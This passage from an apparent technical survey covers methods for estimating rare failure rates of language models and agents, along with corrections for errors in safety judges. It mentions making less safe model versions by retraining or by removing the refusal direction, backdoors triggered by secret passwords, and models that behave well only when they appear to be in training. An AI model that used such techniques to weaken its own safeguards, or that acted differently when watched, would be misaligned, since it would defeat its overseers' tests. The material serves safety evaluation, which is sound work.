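*Iterative Unalignment* presents a method designed for agents. It retrains a copy of the model to make the failure more likely, rather than steering activations, and penalizes the copy for moving too far from the original. The training uses an easily calculated proxy for the failure, such as the probability of a command that the failure requires. It therefore doesn't need examples of the failure, whereas Angell and colleagues' tuning step needs some harmful responses.

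The experiments used GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters, not agents. They covered more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, all with independent reference probabilities. For events that depended on particular tokens appearing and had probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. This doesn't make it 40 or 80 times better than steering, because ordinary sampling needs more samples as events become rarer, so any method looks better against it. The estimates were also rough: for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of GPT-2 estimates from 128 samples fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average.

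### Sampling only from the original model

Liu and colleagues' own method, weighted ensemble sampling, generates many responses in parallel from the unaltered model and pauses them at set points. At each pause, it sorts the partial responses into groups, copies those in promising groups, and drops some from crowded ones. It then adjusts the responses' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

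Suppose 1,000 partial responses start with a weight of 0.001 each, and ten of them look as if they might turn harmful. Those ten have a total weight of 0.01. The method then continues 500 copies of them, each with a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002. The tester sees 50 times as many continuations of the risky openings, and each failure among them counts a fiftieth as much. The estimate is unbiased however the method groups the partial responses, but poor grouping makes it imprecise.

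The best groupings came from the model's activations early in the response and from a toxicity or harmfulness score later. On a small story model with a failure rate of about one in 80,000, the best of the main configurations was 2.2 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The version that used only the score, which doesn't require access to the activations, was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling. On the same prompt, the steered method's average estimate was 35% above the reference value, and its estimates varied slightly more between runs than those from ordinary sampling would have. The grouping method's samples all come from the original model, so they remain usable when the definition of failure changes. Some versions kept their errors below 4% when the researchers broadened the definition of toxicity.

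*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* borrows a different technique from physics. Like MHIS, it takes a random walk, but through responses instead of inputs:

1. Start with an ordinary response and give it a score $\phi$, where higher means closer to the rare behavior.
2. Cut the response at a random point and let the original model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new version if its score is higher. If it is lower, accept it with probability $e^{b(\phi_{\text{new}} - \phi_{\text{old}})}$, where $b$ sets how strongly the process favors high scores.
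4. Repeat many times, then increase $b$ and continue.

The successive versions form a Markov chain, meaning each depends only on the one before. In the long run, the chain visits each response in proportion to $P(o \mid x)\,e^{b\phi(o)}$. The final estimate combines samples from all values of $b$ with some ordinary responses and reweights them to recover the original probabilities. The original model generates every new ending, so its token probabilities cancel out of step 3. The tester therefore needs only the responses and a way to have the model continue a partial one.

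The researchers used TinyStories-8M, a model with eight million parameters that writes simple children's stories. They gave it one prompt and scored its 100-token continuations, first for how hard they were to read and then for how probable they were under the model. For each score, they generated about 400 million tokens with the Markov chains and about as many with ordinary sampling. According to the conference summary, eight million generations included text with properties that, by the method's estimate, occur once in a hundred trillion samples. Some of the hardest text to read was nonsense that repeated one syllable dozens of times, yet the model assigned it a fairly high probability.

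The ordinary sample had about 4.2 million responses, so it can't confirm estimates for outputs much rarer than one in a million. Estimates for the rarest outputs rely on checks within the method itself. The researchers ran several chains, discarded stages where the chains disagreed, and resampled whole chains to get 96% intervals. Doubling the number of steps changed some estimates by nearly 100%, and the researchers consider the estimates "likely of the right order of magnitude". But chains can agree because they have all missed the same kind of failure, and strongly biased chains often got stuck on one repetitive text.

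The main obstacle in safety testing is finding a score that can guide the Markov chain. A judge's yes-or-no label can't, because almost every change leaves it at "no", so the tester needs a graded substitute, such as a count of suspicious words. When *Iterative Unalignment* compared the two methods on events with known probabilities, the Markov chains produced no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

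### Extending a trend from a less safe model

In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri avoid weights altogether. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, measures failures in a series of blends between a safe and a less safe model, then extends the trend to the safe one. At each token, the blend combines the two models' logits:

$$\text{logits}(\alpha) = \alpha\,\text{logits}_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{logits}_{\text{less safe}}$$

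Goodfire, the AI company where Aranguri works, had earlier used a related formula in a method called model diff amplification, which pushes a model beyond its trained behavior. The method reveals rare behaviors but doesn't estimate their rates.

The new method starts at $\alpha = 0.95$, close to the original model at $\alpha = 1$, and moves toward the less safe model in steps of 0.05, drawing ten responses at each step. When at least half of the responses comply with the harmful request, it reverses direction and draws up to 100 responses at each step until it reaches one where none comply. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends the line to $\alpha = 1$ to estimate the original model's rate.

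The estimate can be sensitive to small changes in the counts. In a simplified example with three points, suppose 40 of 100 responses comply at $\alpha = 0.4$, 10 at 0.5 and 3 at 0.6. The fitted line gives a rate of about 1.6 in 10,000 for the original model. If the last count were 1 instead of 3, the line would give seven in a million, about 22 times lower. The stopping rule biases the estimate upward, because a step enters the fit only if its responses include a failure. At a step with a true rate of 0.5%, 100 responses have a 39% chance of including one, and the measured rate is then at least 1%, twice the true rate.

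Pernice and Aranguri tested Logit Path Extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B, using a version with its refusal direction removed as the less safe model. They collected 100,000 responses from the original model to each of 200 harmful requests. They then took the requests that produced no compliance in 100 responses and tried to identify which would produce at least one compliant response in 100,000. Logit Path Extrapolation distinguished these requests from the rest as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses.

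The 30-fold saving is based on how well the method ranks requests, as measured by AUROC. This score is the chance that a randomly chosen request from the riskier group gets a higher estimate than one from the safer group. It would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too high, so this result doesn't show that the method's probabilities are accurate. The method may still be good for choosing which requests to study more closely.

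The method also did better than importance sampling, but that baseline was probably weak. It sampled responses directly from the version of the model without the refusal direction and reweighted them. Its description doesn't mention partial steering, mixing, switching back or searching for good settings, all of which Angell and colleagues used to keep the importance weights stable.

Blending logits makes each token's probability proportional to $P^{\alpha} P_{\text{less safe}}^{1-\alpha}$, so the logarithm of a single response's probability changes linearly with $\alpha$, apart from the correction that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This gives some reason to expect a straight line, but a compliance rate adds up many responses, and the total need not follow one. Suppose one kind of failure becomes rarer as $\alpha$ rises and reaches one in a million in the original model, while another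 occurs once in 10,000 responses at every $\alpha$ because it is unrelated to refusal. With 100 responses per step, a tester would almost certainly see only the first kind and would forecast a rate about 100 times too low. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the trend is empirical and may not hold elsewhere.

The method has the advantage of not multiplying token ratios, whose product can become extremely large on long responses. Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to whole conversations or automated red-teaming, where the tester records only whether each run passed or failed.

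### What each method requires

| Method | Access needed | What has to hold | Guarantee | Rarest rates checked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered importance sampling | Activations and token probabilities | The less safe version produces every important kind of failure | Unbiased, but one run can be far off | About 1 in 80,000 |
| Iterative Unalignment | Model weights, for retraining | The training signal covers every important kind of failure | Unbiased, but one run can be far off | About 1 in a billion, on small models and simple events |
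| Weighted ensemble | Continuing partial responses; activations for the best versions | The groups separate risky openings from safe ones | Unbiased for any grouping, but one run can be far off | About 1 in 80,000 |
| Markov chains | Continuing partial responses | A graded score exists and the chains don't get stuck | Correct only in the long run | About 1 in a million |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Logits of the original and a less safe version | The straight-line trend continues | None | Ranking of requests only |

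Outside testers usually can't see a commercial model's activations or full token probabilities, so they can use only the Markov chains and the weaker form of the weighted ensemble. Developers can use any of these methods on their own models.

Testers can first try any method on requests that fail about once in 1,000 times, where ordinary sampling can reliably check the estimate. Accuracy at that rate doesn't guarantee accuracy at one in a million, because most failures may be of a different kind at lower rates. Two methods that rely on the same refusal direction can miss the same failures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between methods that search differently.

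## Can a rate be estimated without ever producing the failure by chance?

Importance sampling still requires observing failures, whether on dangerous prompts or in responses from a less safe model. Two other methods avoid waiting for failures to occur. One breaks a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common and multiplies their probabilities. The other produces no failures and instead uses the model's activations on ordinary inputs to calculate how often they would deviate far enough to cause one.

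### Breaking a rare event into stages

Eshra and colleagues' method of raising a severity threshold in stages is an example of multilevel splitting, which comes from statistical physics. Testers give every sample a score $s$ that rises toward failure, and choose thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, the last of which counts as failure. The probability of failure is then a product:

$$\Pr[s \ge L_K] = \Pr[s \ge L_1]\,\prod_{k=2}^{K} \Pr[s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}]$$

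The testers discard the samples below the first threshold and replace them with copies of those that passed. They then alter the copies at random, rejecting any change that drops a copy back below the threshold, and repeat the process at the next threshold. If a tenth of the samples pass at each of six thresholds, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

With $N$ independent samples per stage and pass rates $p_k$, the relative error is about

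$$\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1-p_k}{N p_k}}$$

With six stages that one in ten samples pass, the relative error is $\sqrt{54/N}$, where $N$ is the number of samples per stage. A relative error of 10% takes 5,400 samples per stage, or 32,400 in all, whereas naive sampling would need 100 million. The actual amount of computation is higher because copies of the same survivor start out identical, and it can take many alterations to make them independent.

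Webb and colleagues brought the method to neural networks in 2019, using it to test image classifiers. Parulekar and Liu say it is hard to apply directly to language models because text can't be altered by tiny amounts, as the pixels of an image can.

Like the Markov chains described earlier, the method needs a graded score instead of a judge's yes-or-no label. If the score rises toward only one kind of failure, testers will discard unfinished responses that could have led to other kinds. When a model writes a response token by token, the ideal score for an unfinished response would be the probability that it ends in failure. Nobody knows that probability, so testers need a substitute.

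The weighted ensemble of Liu and colleagues is a form of splitting, and its results depend heavily on how the partial responses are grouped. They tested it on the story prompt with a failure rate of about one in 80,000. When they grouped partial responses at random, about 91% of runs found no failures, compared with 3% for the best grouping and the 84% that ordinary sampling would give at the same budget.

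Splitting was less helpful on Llama-3.1-8B, where it was no more accurate overall than ordinary sampling. Averaged over five runs, the splitting estimates missed the three reference rates by 14%, 16% and 26%. These failures were too common for splitting to offer much advantage.

### Milestones for agents

Tasks for AI agents often have natural stages. Phuong and colleagues introduced the milestone method in 2024 to estimate whether agents could complete dangerous tasks that they almost never finish. Testers divide the task into steps, start the agent at the beginning of each step as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates.

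*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on ten harmless tasks, such as debugging a program or following clues through a series of folders. GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 attempted each whole task 100 times and each milestone 100 times. When a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell within the method's 97.5% limits on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the method's estimate was too low on all ten tasks, and the true rate fell outside the limits on seven.

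| Task | Milestone estimate | Every milestone required | Only the final answer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clues in folders | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Modifying a program twice | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

The estimates are too low because agents can reach the right answer by several routes, and multiplying milestone probabilities counts only one. For dangerous tasks, this error makes the agent look safer than it is. The program-modifying task was the only one with a success rate below 20%, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare successes. The agent succeeded in three of 100 full runs on that task, but the exact 95% interval still starts at 0.6%, six times the milestone estimate.

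Phuong and colleagues also proposed having an expert help the agent and then correcting for the help. The expert looks through possible next steps, from the most to the least probable, and picks the first useful one. If that step is the $i$-th on the list, the method multiplies the estimate by $1/(i(i+1))$. This factor is at most one half, even when every option would have worked. On a task that only required doubling a number repeatedly, the agent succeeded in 96% of runs, but the method's estimate was 0.4%, the product of eight factors of one half.

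*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much milestones can add when every run fails, using one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks. Two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of the task's four milestones, for 40 failures in total. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would put a 97.5% upper bound of 8.8% on the success rate. Forty failures spread over four milestones give a bound of 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600, provided that the agent has to pass all four and that the success rates measured in the test also apply in real use.

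The bound also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing the task stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts at individual milestones. If the agent keeps its progress, that chance stays below 1% for only ten attempts.

The test can't show whether its success rates carry over to real use. Suppose that in 5% of runs the agent finds a trick that gets it past every milestone, and otherwise it always fails. If it starts afresh at each of four milestones, it passes each one 5% of the time, and multiplying those rates gives about six in a million, although the true success rate is 5%. Højmark and colleagues partly avoided this problem by starting each milestone from transcripts in which the agent had passed the previous one, so a trick recorded in the transcript would carry over. Starting from a human-written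 solution, as Phuong and colleagues did, would lose the trick. *Benchmarking the Residual*, a 2026 proposal, recommends fixing in advance the files, history and remaining budget that the agent receives at each stage, and testing the same model, tools and memory that users get.

### Estimating the tail from activations

Splitting still has to reach the failure. Wu and Hilton wanted methods that work even when nobody can find an input that causes a failure. They tried two such methods in their benchmark, where a failure means that the model's most probable output is a particular target token.

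The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), records how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit on ordinary inputs. It treats this gap as following a bell curve and calculates how often the gap would close. If the target is 10 units behind on average, with a standard deviation of 2, it has to be five standard deviations above its average to win. Under a bell curve, that happens about once in 3.5 million inputs. But the answer depends almost entirely on the shape of the tail. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom looks similar near the center but has heavier tails. With the same mean and standard deviation, it gives about one in 1,500. (The version in the benchmark used a related formula with constants fitted to the true probabilities.)

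Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) assumes less about the shape. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on $n$ ordinary inputs and record the activations just before the model converts them into logits. Rescale them so that their components are uncorrelated and equally spread out.
2. Find the shortest vector of rescaled activations that would make the model output the target token. This gives the direction in which the target is easiest to reach.
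3. Split each recorded activation vector into a part $a$ along that direction and a remainder $b$.
4. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, and calculate the share of combinations that would produce the target.

QLD gets about 4.3 billion combinations of $a$ and $b$ from 65,536 inputs. It doesn't need to check them one by one, because sorting the values of $a$ makes it possible to count how many produce the failure with each $b$.

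The combinations are realistic only if $a$ and $b$ are independent, and step 1 guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose the target appears only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme once in 1,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the target appears once in a million inputs. If they are always extreme together, it appears once in 1,000, and if they are never extreme together, it never appears. QLD would estimate one in a million in every case. A correlation of zero across all inputs doesn't show which case applies to the few extreme ones.

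### Why ARC continued after search won

Both search methods beat QLD in Wu and Hilton's own scoring, but Wu and Hilton and ARC still preferred to work on methods like QLD. One reason is that search sometimes can't succeed. It fails in the earlier example of a cryptographic hash, where treating the outputs as random still gives the right probability. However, treating outputs as random would give the wrong probability for a model with a backdoor that produces one particular output in response to a secret password, unless the calculation included the backdoor.

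The other reason is that an estimate could be used in training. If the estimated failure rate is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, developers can calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the estimate, then adjust the parameters to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. Lowering an estimate based on activations could also reduce failures that no search had found. ARC is particularly interested in models that behave well only when they appear to be in training, since their failures might not show up in any test.

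This was a proposal, and Wu and Hilton's experiments only measured probabilities. QLD would need smoothing before it could be used this way, because its estimate is a share of combinations, which changes in jumps. Training could also make the estimate less accurate instead of fixing the model. In the example above, training might make each part extreme on only one in 10,000 inputs, with both extreme on the same inputs. QLD's estimate would fall from one in a million to one in 100 million, while the true rate rose to one in 10,000.

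More recent work from ARC avoids sampling. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method in a 2026 paper by Wilson Wu and colleagues calculates the distribution of activations from a network's weights, and can outperform sampling even on rare events. So far the method applies to wide networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, not to trained language models.

### Splitting inside the model

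Parulekar and Liu combined the two ideas in a method called Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS). Activations are continuous, so the method can alter them by small amounts, as Webb and colleagues did with images:

1. Record activations on 65,536 ordinary inputs, rescale them as in QLD, and describe them with a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom for each component.
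2. Start with 2,000 of the recorded activation vectors. Score each by the target's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens, so that a score of zero or more means failure.
3. Set the threshold so that about 40% pass, discard the rest, and replace them with copies of the survivors.
4. Alter each vector in 900 small random steps that favor typical activations, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold.
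5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the shares that passed.

Estimating a probability of one in a million takes about 15 rounds. QLD also treats components as independent, but the assumed distribution is explicit in GA-AMLS, so testers can replace it with a better one.

### Which error costs more?

Whether GA-AMLS beats QLD depends on how the loss treats underestimates. The Itakura–Saito loss from Wu and Hilton's benchmark penalizes them heavily and can't score an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu proposed a more flexible version, the shifted-power loss. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$, it is

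$$p^{\alpha-2}\int_p^q \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two kinds of error, and the small shift $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. With no shift, the losses for a factor of ten are:

| Loss | Ten times too high | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0$ (squared error, rescaled) | 40.5 | 0.405 |
| $\alpha = 1.5$ | 2.96 | 2.96 |
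| $\alpha = 2$ (Itakura–Saito) | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| $\alpha = 3$ | 0.405 | 40.5 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for comparing methods neutrally and 3 to 6 for auditing catastrophic risks, where a false alarm costs much less than a missed danger. They reran Wu and Hilton's benchmark with two of these settings, after fixing a bug in the public QLD code that had made QLD look worse. ITGIS and MHIS are the two search methods. The average losses were:

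| Method | $\alpha = 1.5$: 1, 2 and 4 layers | $\alpha = 2$: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,550 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,020, 857 |
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

GA-AMLS does best when overestimates and underestimates count equally, although the two-layer result is nearly a tie because of one of the eight input distributions, strings of hexadecimal characters. Without that distribution, GA-AMLS would average 19 and QLD 52. QLD does best when underestimates count more, because its estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

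The averages in the right-hand column mostly reflect a few very low estimates. At $\alpha = 2$, the loss for a large underestimate roughly equals the factor by which the estimate is too low. An estimate of zero for a token with a true probability of one in ten million gives a loss of about 300,000, a figure set by the researchers' choice of $\varepsilon$. The search methods often returned zero, so their losses depend heavily on that choice.

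The choice of loss also affects what an uncertain tester should report. Suppose a rate is equally likely to be one in 100,000 or one in ten million. The expected number of failures depends on the average of the two, about five in a million, and reporting that average minimizes the expected Itakura–Saito loss. Parulekar and Liu say their loss has the same property, but its factor $p^{\alpha-2}$ changes the best answer whenever $\alpha$ isn't 2. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the best answer is one in a million, which would understate the expected number of failures by a factor of five.

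### How far to trust the activation estimates

Repeating GA-AMLS gives little indication of how wrong its estimates are. Parulekar and Liu ran it five times on each of 264 targets, and the runs usually agreed to within about 25%. The errors varied far more from one token to another, typically by a factor of five to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the inputs. QLD's runs agreed even more closely, but its errors varied by a factor of four to about 60.

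The largest errors seem to come from the assumed shape of the tail. In a check on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, the estimate was at least 1,000 times too low for one token with a Student-t distribution and for 11 with a bell curve. A version of the Student-t distribution that lets components become extreme together produced no errors that large on the same tokens. A tester with a real model wouldn't have the true probabilities needed to tell which shape was right, although Parulekar and Liu chose their settings using tokens common enough to measure by ordinary sampling.

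Both methods can also count activations that no actual text would produce. GA-AMLS takes nearly seven minutes per token on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD. Before testers could apply either method to harmful responses instead of the benchmark's single tokens, they would need a way to tell from the activations that a failure is coming.

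## How do a judge's mistakes distort a rare rate, and can they be corrected?

The methods described so far treat the judge's labels as correct, but a judge can miss harmful responses and flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity, $s$, is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Its specificity, $c$, is the share of harmless responses that it leaves unflagged, so $1-c$ is its false-flag rate. A "positive" here means a harmful response, whereas Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the word for a correct answer, which swaps sensitivity and specificity.

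### From the true rate to the flagged rate

If the true behavior rate is $R$, the judge flags a share $s$ of the failures and a share $1-c$ of everything else. The flagged rate is therefore

$$F = sR + (1-c)(1-R)$$

Suppose the true rate is one in 10,000, and the judge's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 99.9%. A million responses include 100 failures, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless responses. The flagged rate is 1,090 per million, about eleven times the true rate, and only 8% of the flags are real. If a fix halves the true rate, the flagged rate falls by only 4%.

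The same judge works well when failures are common:

| True rate | Flags per million responses | Share of flags that are real | Fall in flagged rate if the true rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,990 | 90% | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,899 | 47% | 24% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,090 | 8% | 4% |
| 1 in a million | 1,001 | 0.09% | 0.04% |

False flags and misses cancel out when the true rate of harm is $R = (1-c)/\bigl((1-c)+(1-s)\bigr)$, which is about 1% for this judge. The judge overstates harm when the true rate is lower than this and understates it when the true rate is higher. When harm is very rare, the flagged rate mostly measures the judge's false-flag rate.

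In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate the share of views that go to forbidden content. They point out that if both the violation rate and the false-flag rate are 0.1%, about half of the flags are false, so they write the judge's instructions mainly to reduce false flags, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum. They also treat a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until specialists have checked the flagged items that contributed most to it.

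### How often safety judges are wrong

A specificity of 99.9% is much higher than recent studies of safety judges have found. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting audio-language models, people labeled 500 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The judge had flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses, or 14%, and missed three of the 186 unsafe ones.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compares a judge with two safety experts on 270 responses and reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. These are shares of all 270 responses (10 false flags and 26 misses), not the error rates used in the formula. The paper's other figures imply that about 195 of the responses were harmful and 75 harmless, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful responses and flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. The paper calls its reported harm rates conservative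 lower bounds because misses outnumbered false flags, but that happened only because most of the sampled responses were harmful. With these error rates, the judge would overstate any true harm rate below 50%.

Both papers study attacks on models. Responses to attacks are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones, so these error rates may not apply to everyday traffic. The samples are also too small to show that a judge is good enough for rare behavior. Even if the judge had flagged none of the 314 safe responses, its false-flag rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of three.

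The largest of these audits is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), with 6,642 human labels on responses that four open models gave under several kinds of attack. The StrongREJECT judge had flagged all of these responses, but people rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. Angell and colleagues used the same judge to count harmful responses. Four other judges did little better than chance at separating harmful from harmless responses on a balanced subset of the labeled responses. The selection left out the plain refusals that judges usually get right, so this result doesn't mean that judges are guessing in general. The audit also doesn't show how many failures the first judge missed. But errors among flagged responses matter most for a rare-event estimate, because the estimate is based on those responses.

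Getting a second label, from the same judge or another one, helps only if the mistakes are independent. Suppose the judge in the central example labels each response twice, and a response counts as harmful only if it gets two flags. With independent mistakes, the false-flag rate would drop from one in 1,000 to one in a million, the sensitivity would drop to 81%, and 99% of double flags would be real. If the same harmless responses mislead the judge every time, the second label removes no false flags. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds that a judge that is wrong about an answer once tends to be wrong about it again, and that other judges tend to make the same mistake. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously on some kinds of request and were still consistently wrong.

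Human labelers also disagree with each other. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers labeled 240 responses that they had chosen partly because automatic judges disagreed about them. Even after the researchers settled their differences, only 132 responses had a clear label, and the rest were ambiguous or only partly compliant. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the 132. Some apparent judge error is therefore uncertainty about what counts as misbehavior. Dobi and colleagues find that most of their judge's false flags are borderline cases, but they count them as errors because the metric has to follow the written policy.

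### Subtracting the false flags

If the judge's error rates are known, solving the equation for the flagged rate gives the true rate:

$$\hat R = \frac{\hat F - (1-c)}{s - (1-c)}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. It subtracts the false flags and then scales up the remainder to allow for misses. In the central example, (0.00109 − 0.001)/0.899 gives the true rate of one in 10,000.

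In practice, testers have to estimate $s$ and $c$ from a calibration set of responses that people have labeled as well as the judge. Suppose it has $m_1$ harmful and $m_0$ harmless responses, and the judge alone labels another $n$. Lee and colleagues give the variance as approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) \approx \frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{F(1-F)}{n} + \frac{(1-R)^2\,c(1-c)}{m_0} + \frac{R^2\,s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

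The three terms are the uncertainties in the flagged rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. Sensitivity is the easiest to estimate in this example, because 100 labeled harmful responses contribute a relative error of only about 3%. Measuring the flagged rate takes about 13.5 million judged responses for a relative error of 10%, compared with one million if the judge were perfect. That may be feasible because no person has to read them.

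Specificity is the obstacle. Even with unlimited judged responses and a known sensitivity, a standard error of one-third of the true rate takes

$$m_0 \approx \frac{0.001}{(0.899 \times 0.000033)^2} \approx 1.1 \text{ million}$$

harmless responses with human labels. A standard error of one-tenth takes about 12 million. People who read 1.1 million randomly chosen responses would find about 110 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10% without using a judge at all.

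Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. For a rare behavior and a judge with 90% sensitivity, the false-flag rate must be below about 0.7 times the true rate. Here that limit is about seven in 100,000, and the judge's false-flag rate is 14 times that. The correction can be worthwhile for common outcomes. GPT-4.1-mini met their condition on one benchmark of AI responses to everyday instructions, but none of the seven judges they tried met it on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses.

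With too few labels, the corrected rate can be negative. In a calibration set of 10,000 harmless responses, the judge flags ten on average. In about 42% of such sets it flags eleven or more, and the correction then subtracts more than the whole flagged rate. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) describes negative estimates as a common problem with this method and warns against treating sensitivity and specificity as known when they come from a sample. Replacing a negative estimate with zero would make the model look safe when there were too few labels to tell.

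Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give an example from medicine. Of 225 pregnant participants in a survey, 12 tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. The validation data for the test included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The correction lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Without that false positive, the correction would have raised the estimate to 5.7%.

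An early survey of Covid antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had the same difficulty. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* puts the test's specificity at about 99.5%, with a plausible range of 98.8% to 99.8%. In one reanalysis, the share of people who had been infected could have been anywhere from zero to 2.1%.

The correction also assumes that the judge has the same error rates in the calibration set and in the traffic being measured. Suppose the false-flag rate is 0.10% in the calibration set but 0.09% in traffic, perhaps because the calibration set has more borderline responses. The corrected rate is then about minus one in 100,000, and collecting more labels doesn't fix this. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking that $s+c-1$ is well above zero before trusting a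 correction, and shows that a comparison between models can reverse when the judge's errors differ between them. The central example passes this check easily, with $s+c-1$ at 0.899, but its corrected rate is still unreliable because the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), people label $m$ randomly chosen responses. The tester then subtracts the judge's average error on those responses from the flagged rate:

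$$\hat R_{\text{PPI}} = \hat F - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat y_j - y_j)$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the judge's label and $y_j$ the human one. The estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) points out that survey statisticians have long used the same formula.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

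$$\hat R_\lambda = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat F - \bar{\hat y})$$

Here $\bar y$ is the share of the $m$ responses that people labeled harmful, and $\bar{\hat y}$ is the share that the judge labeled harmful. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction when people label a random sample, and that PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ has the lowest variance possible in large samples with yes-or-no labels. Their simulations used true rates from 10% to 90%. They also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of models, using human labels for a tenth of the data. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen.

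None of those outcomes was rare. Applying their formulas to the central example, with unlimited judge labels, gives a less encouraging result:

| Method | Random human labels for 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.0 million |
| Rogan-Gladen | 12.5 million |
| PPI | 10.1 million |
| PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ | 0.93 million |

Ordinary PPI does worse than using human labels alone because the human-labeled sample has ten false flags for every real failure, and random variation in the number of false flags adds noise to the estimate. PPI++ avoids this by setting $\lambda$ to about 0.08, so that each flag counts as roughly 8% of a failure, but it improves on human labels alone by only 7%.

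Even that advantage assumes that the tester knows the best $\lambda$. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that with few labels PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone. When failures are rare, even a large number of labels can be too few. In the central example, a random sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing no failures. If it contains none, the estimated $\lambda$ is zero, and so is the estimated rate, however many responses the judge has flagged.

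Adding harmful responses to the calibration set to solve this problem biases the standard PPI estimate. If half the set is harmful, and the judge misses 10% of harmful responses and flags 0.1% of harmless ones, the PPI formula adds about five percentage points to the flagged rate. The estimate is then about 5% when the true rate is 0.01%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it stays valid when the calibration set has a different share of failures from the test data, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Testers can also correct PPI by weighting each calibration response according to how likely it was to be selected, if they know that probability.

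### Having people read the flags

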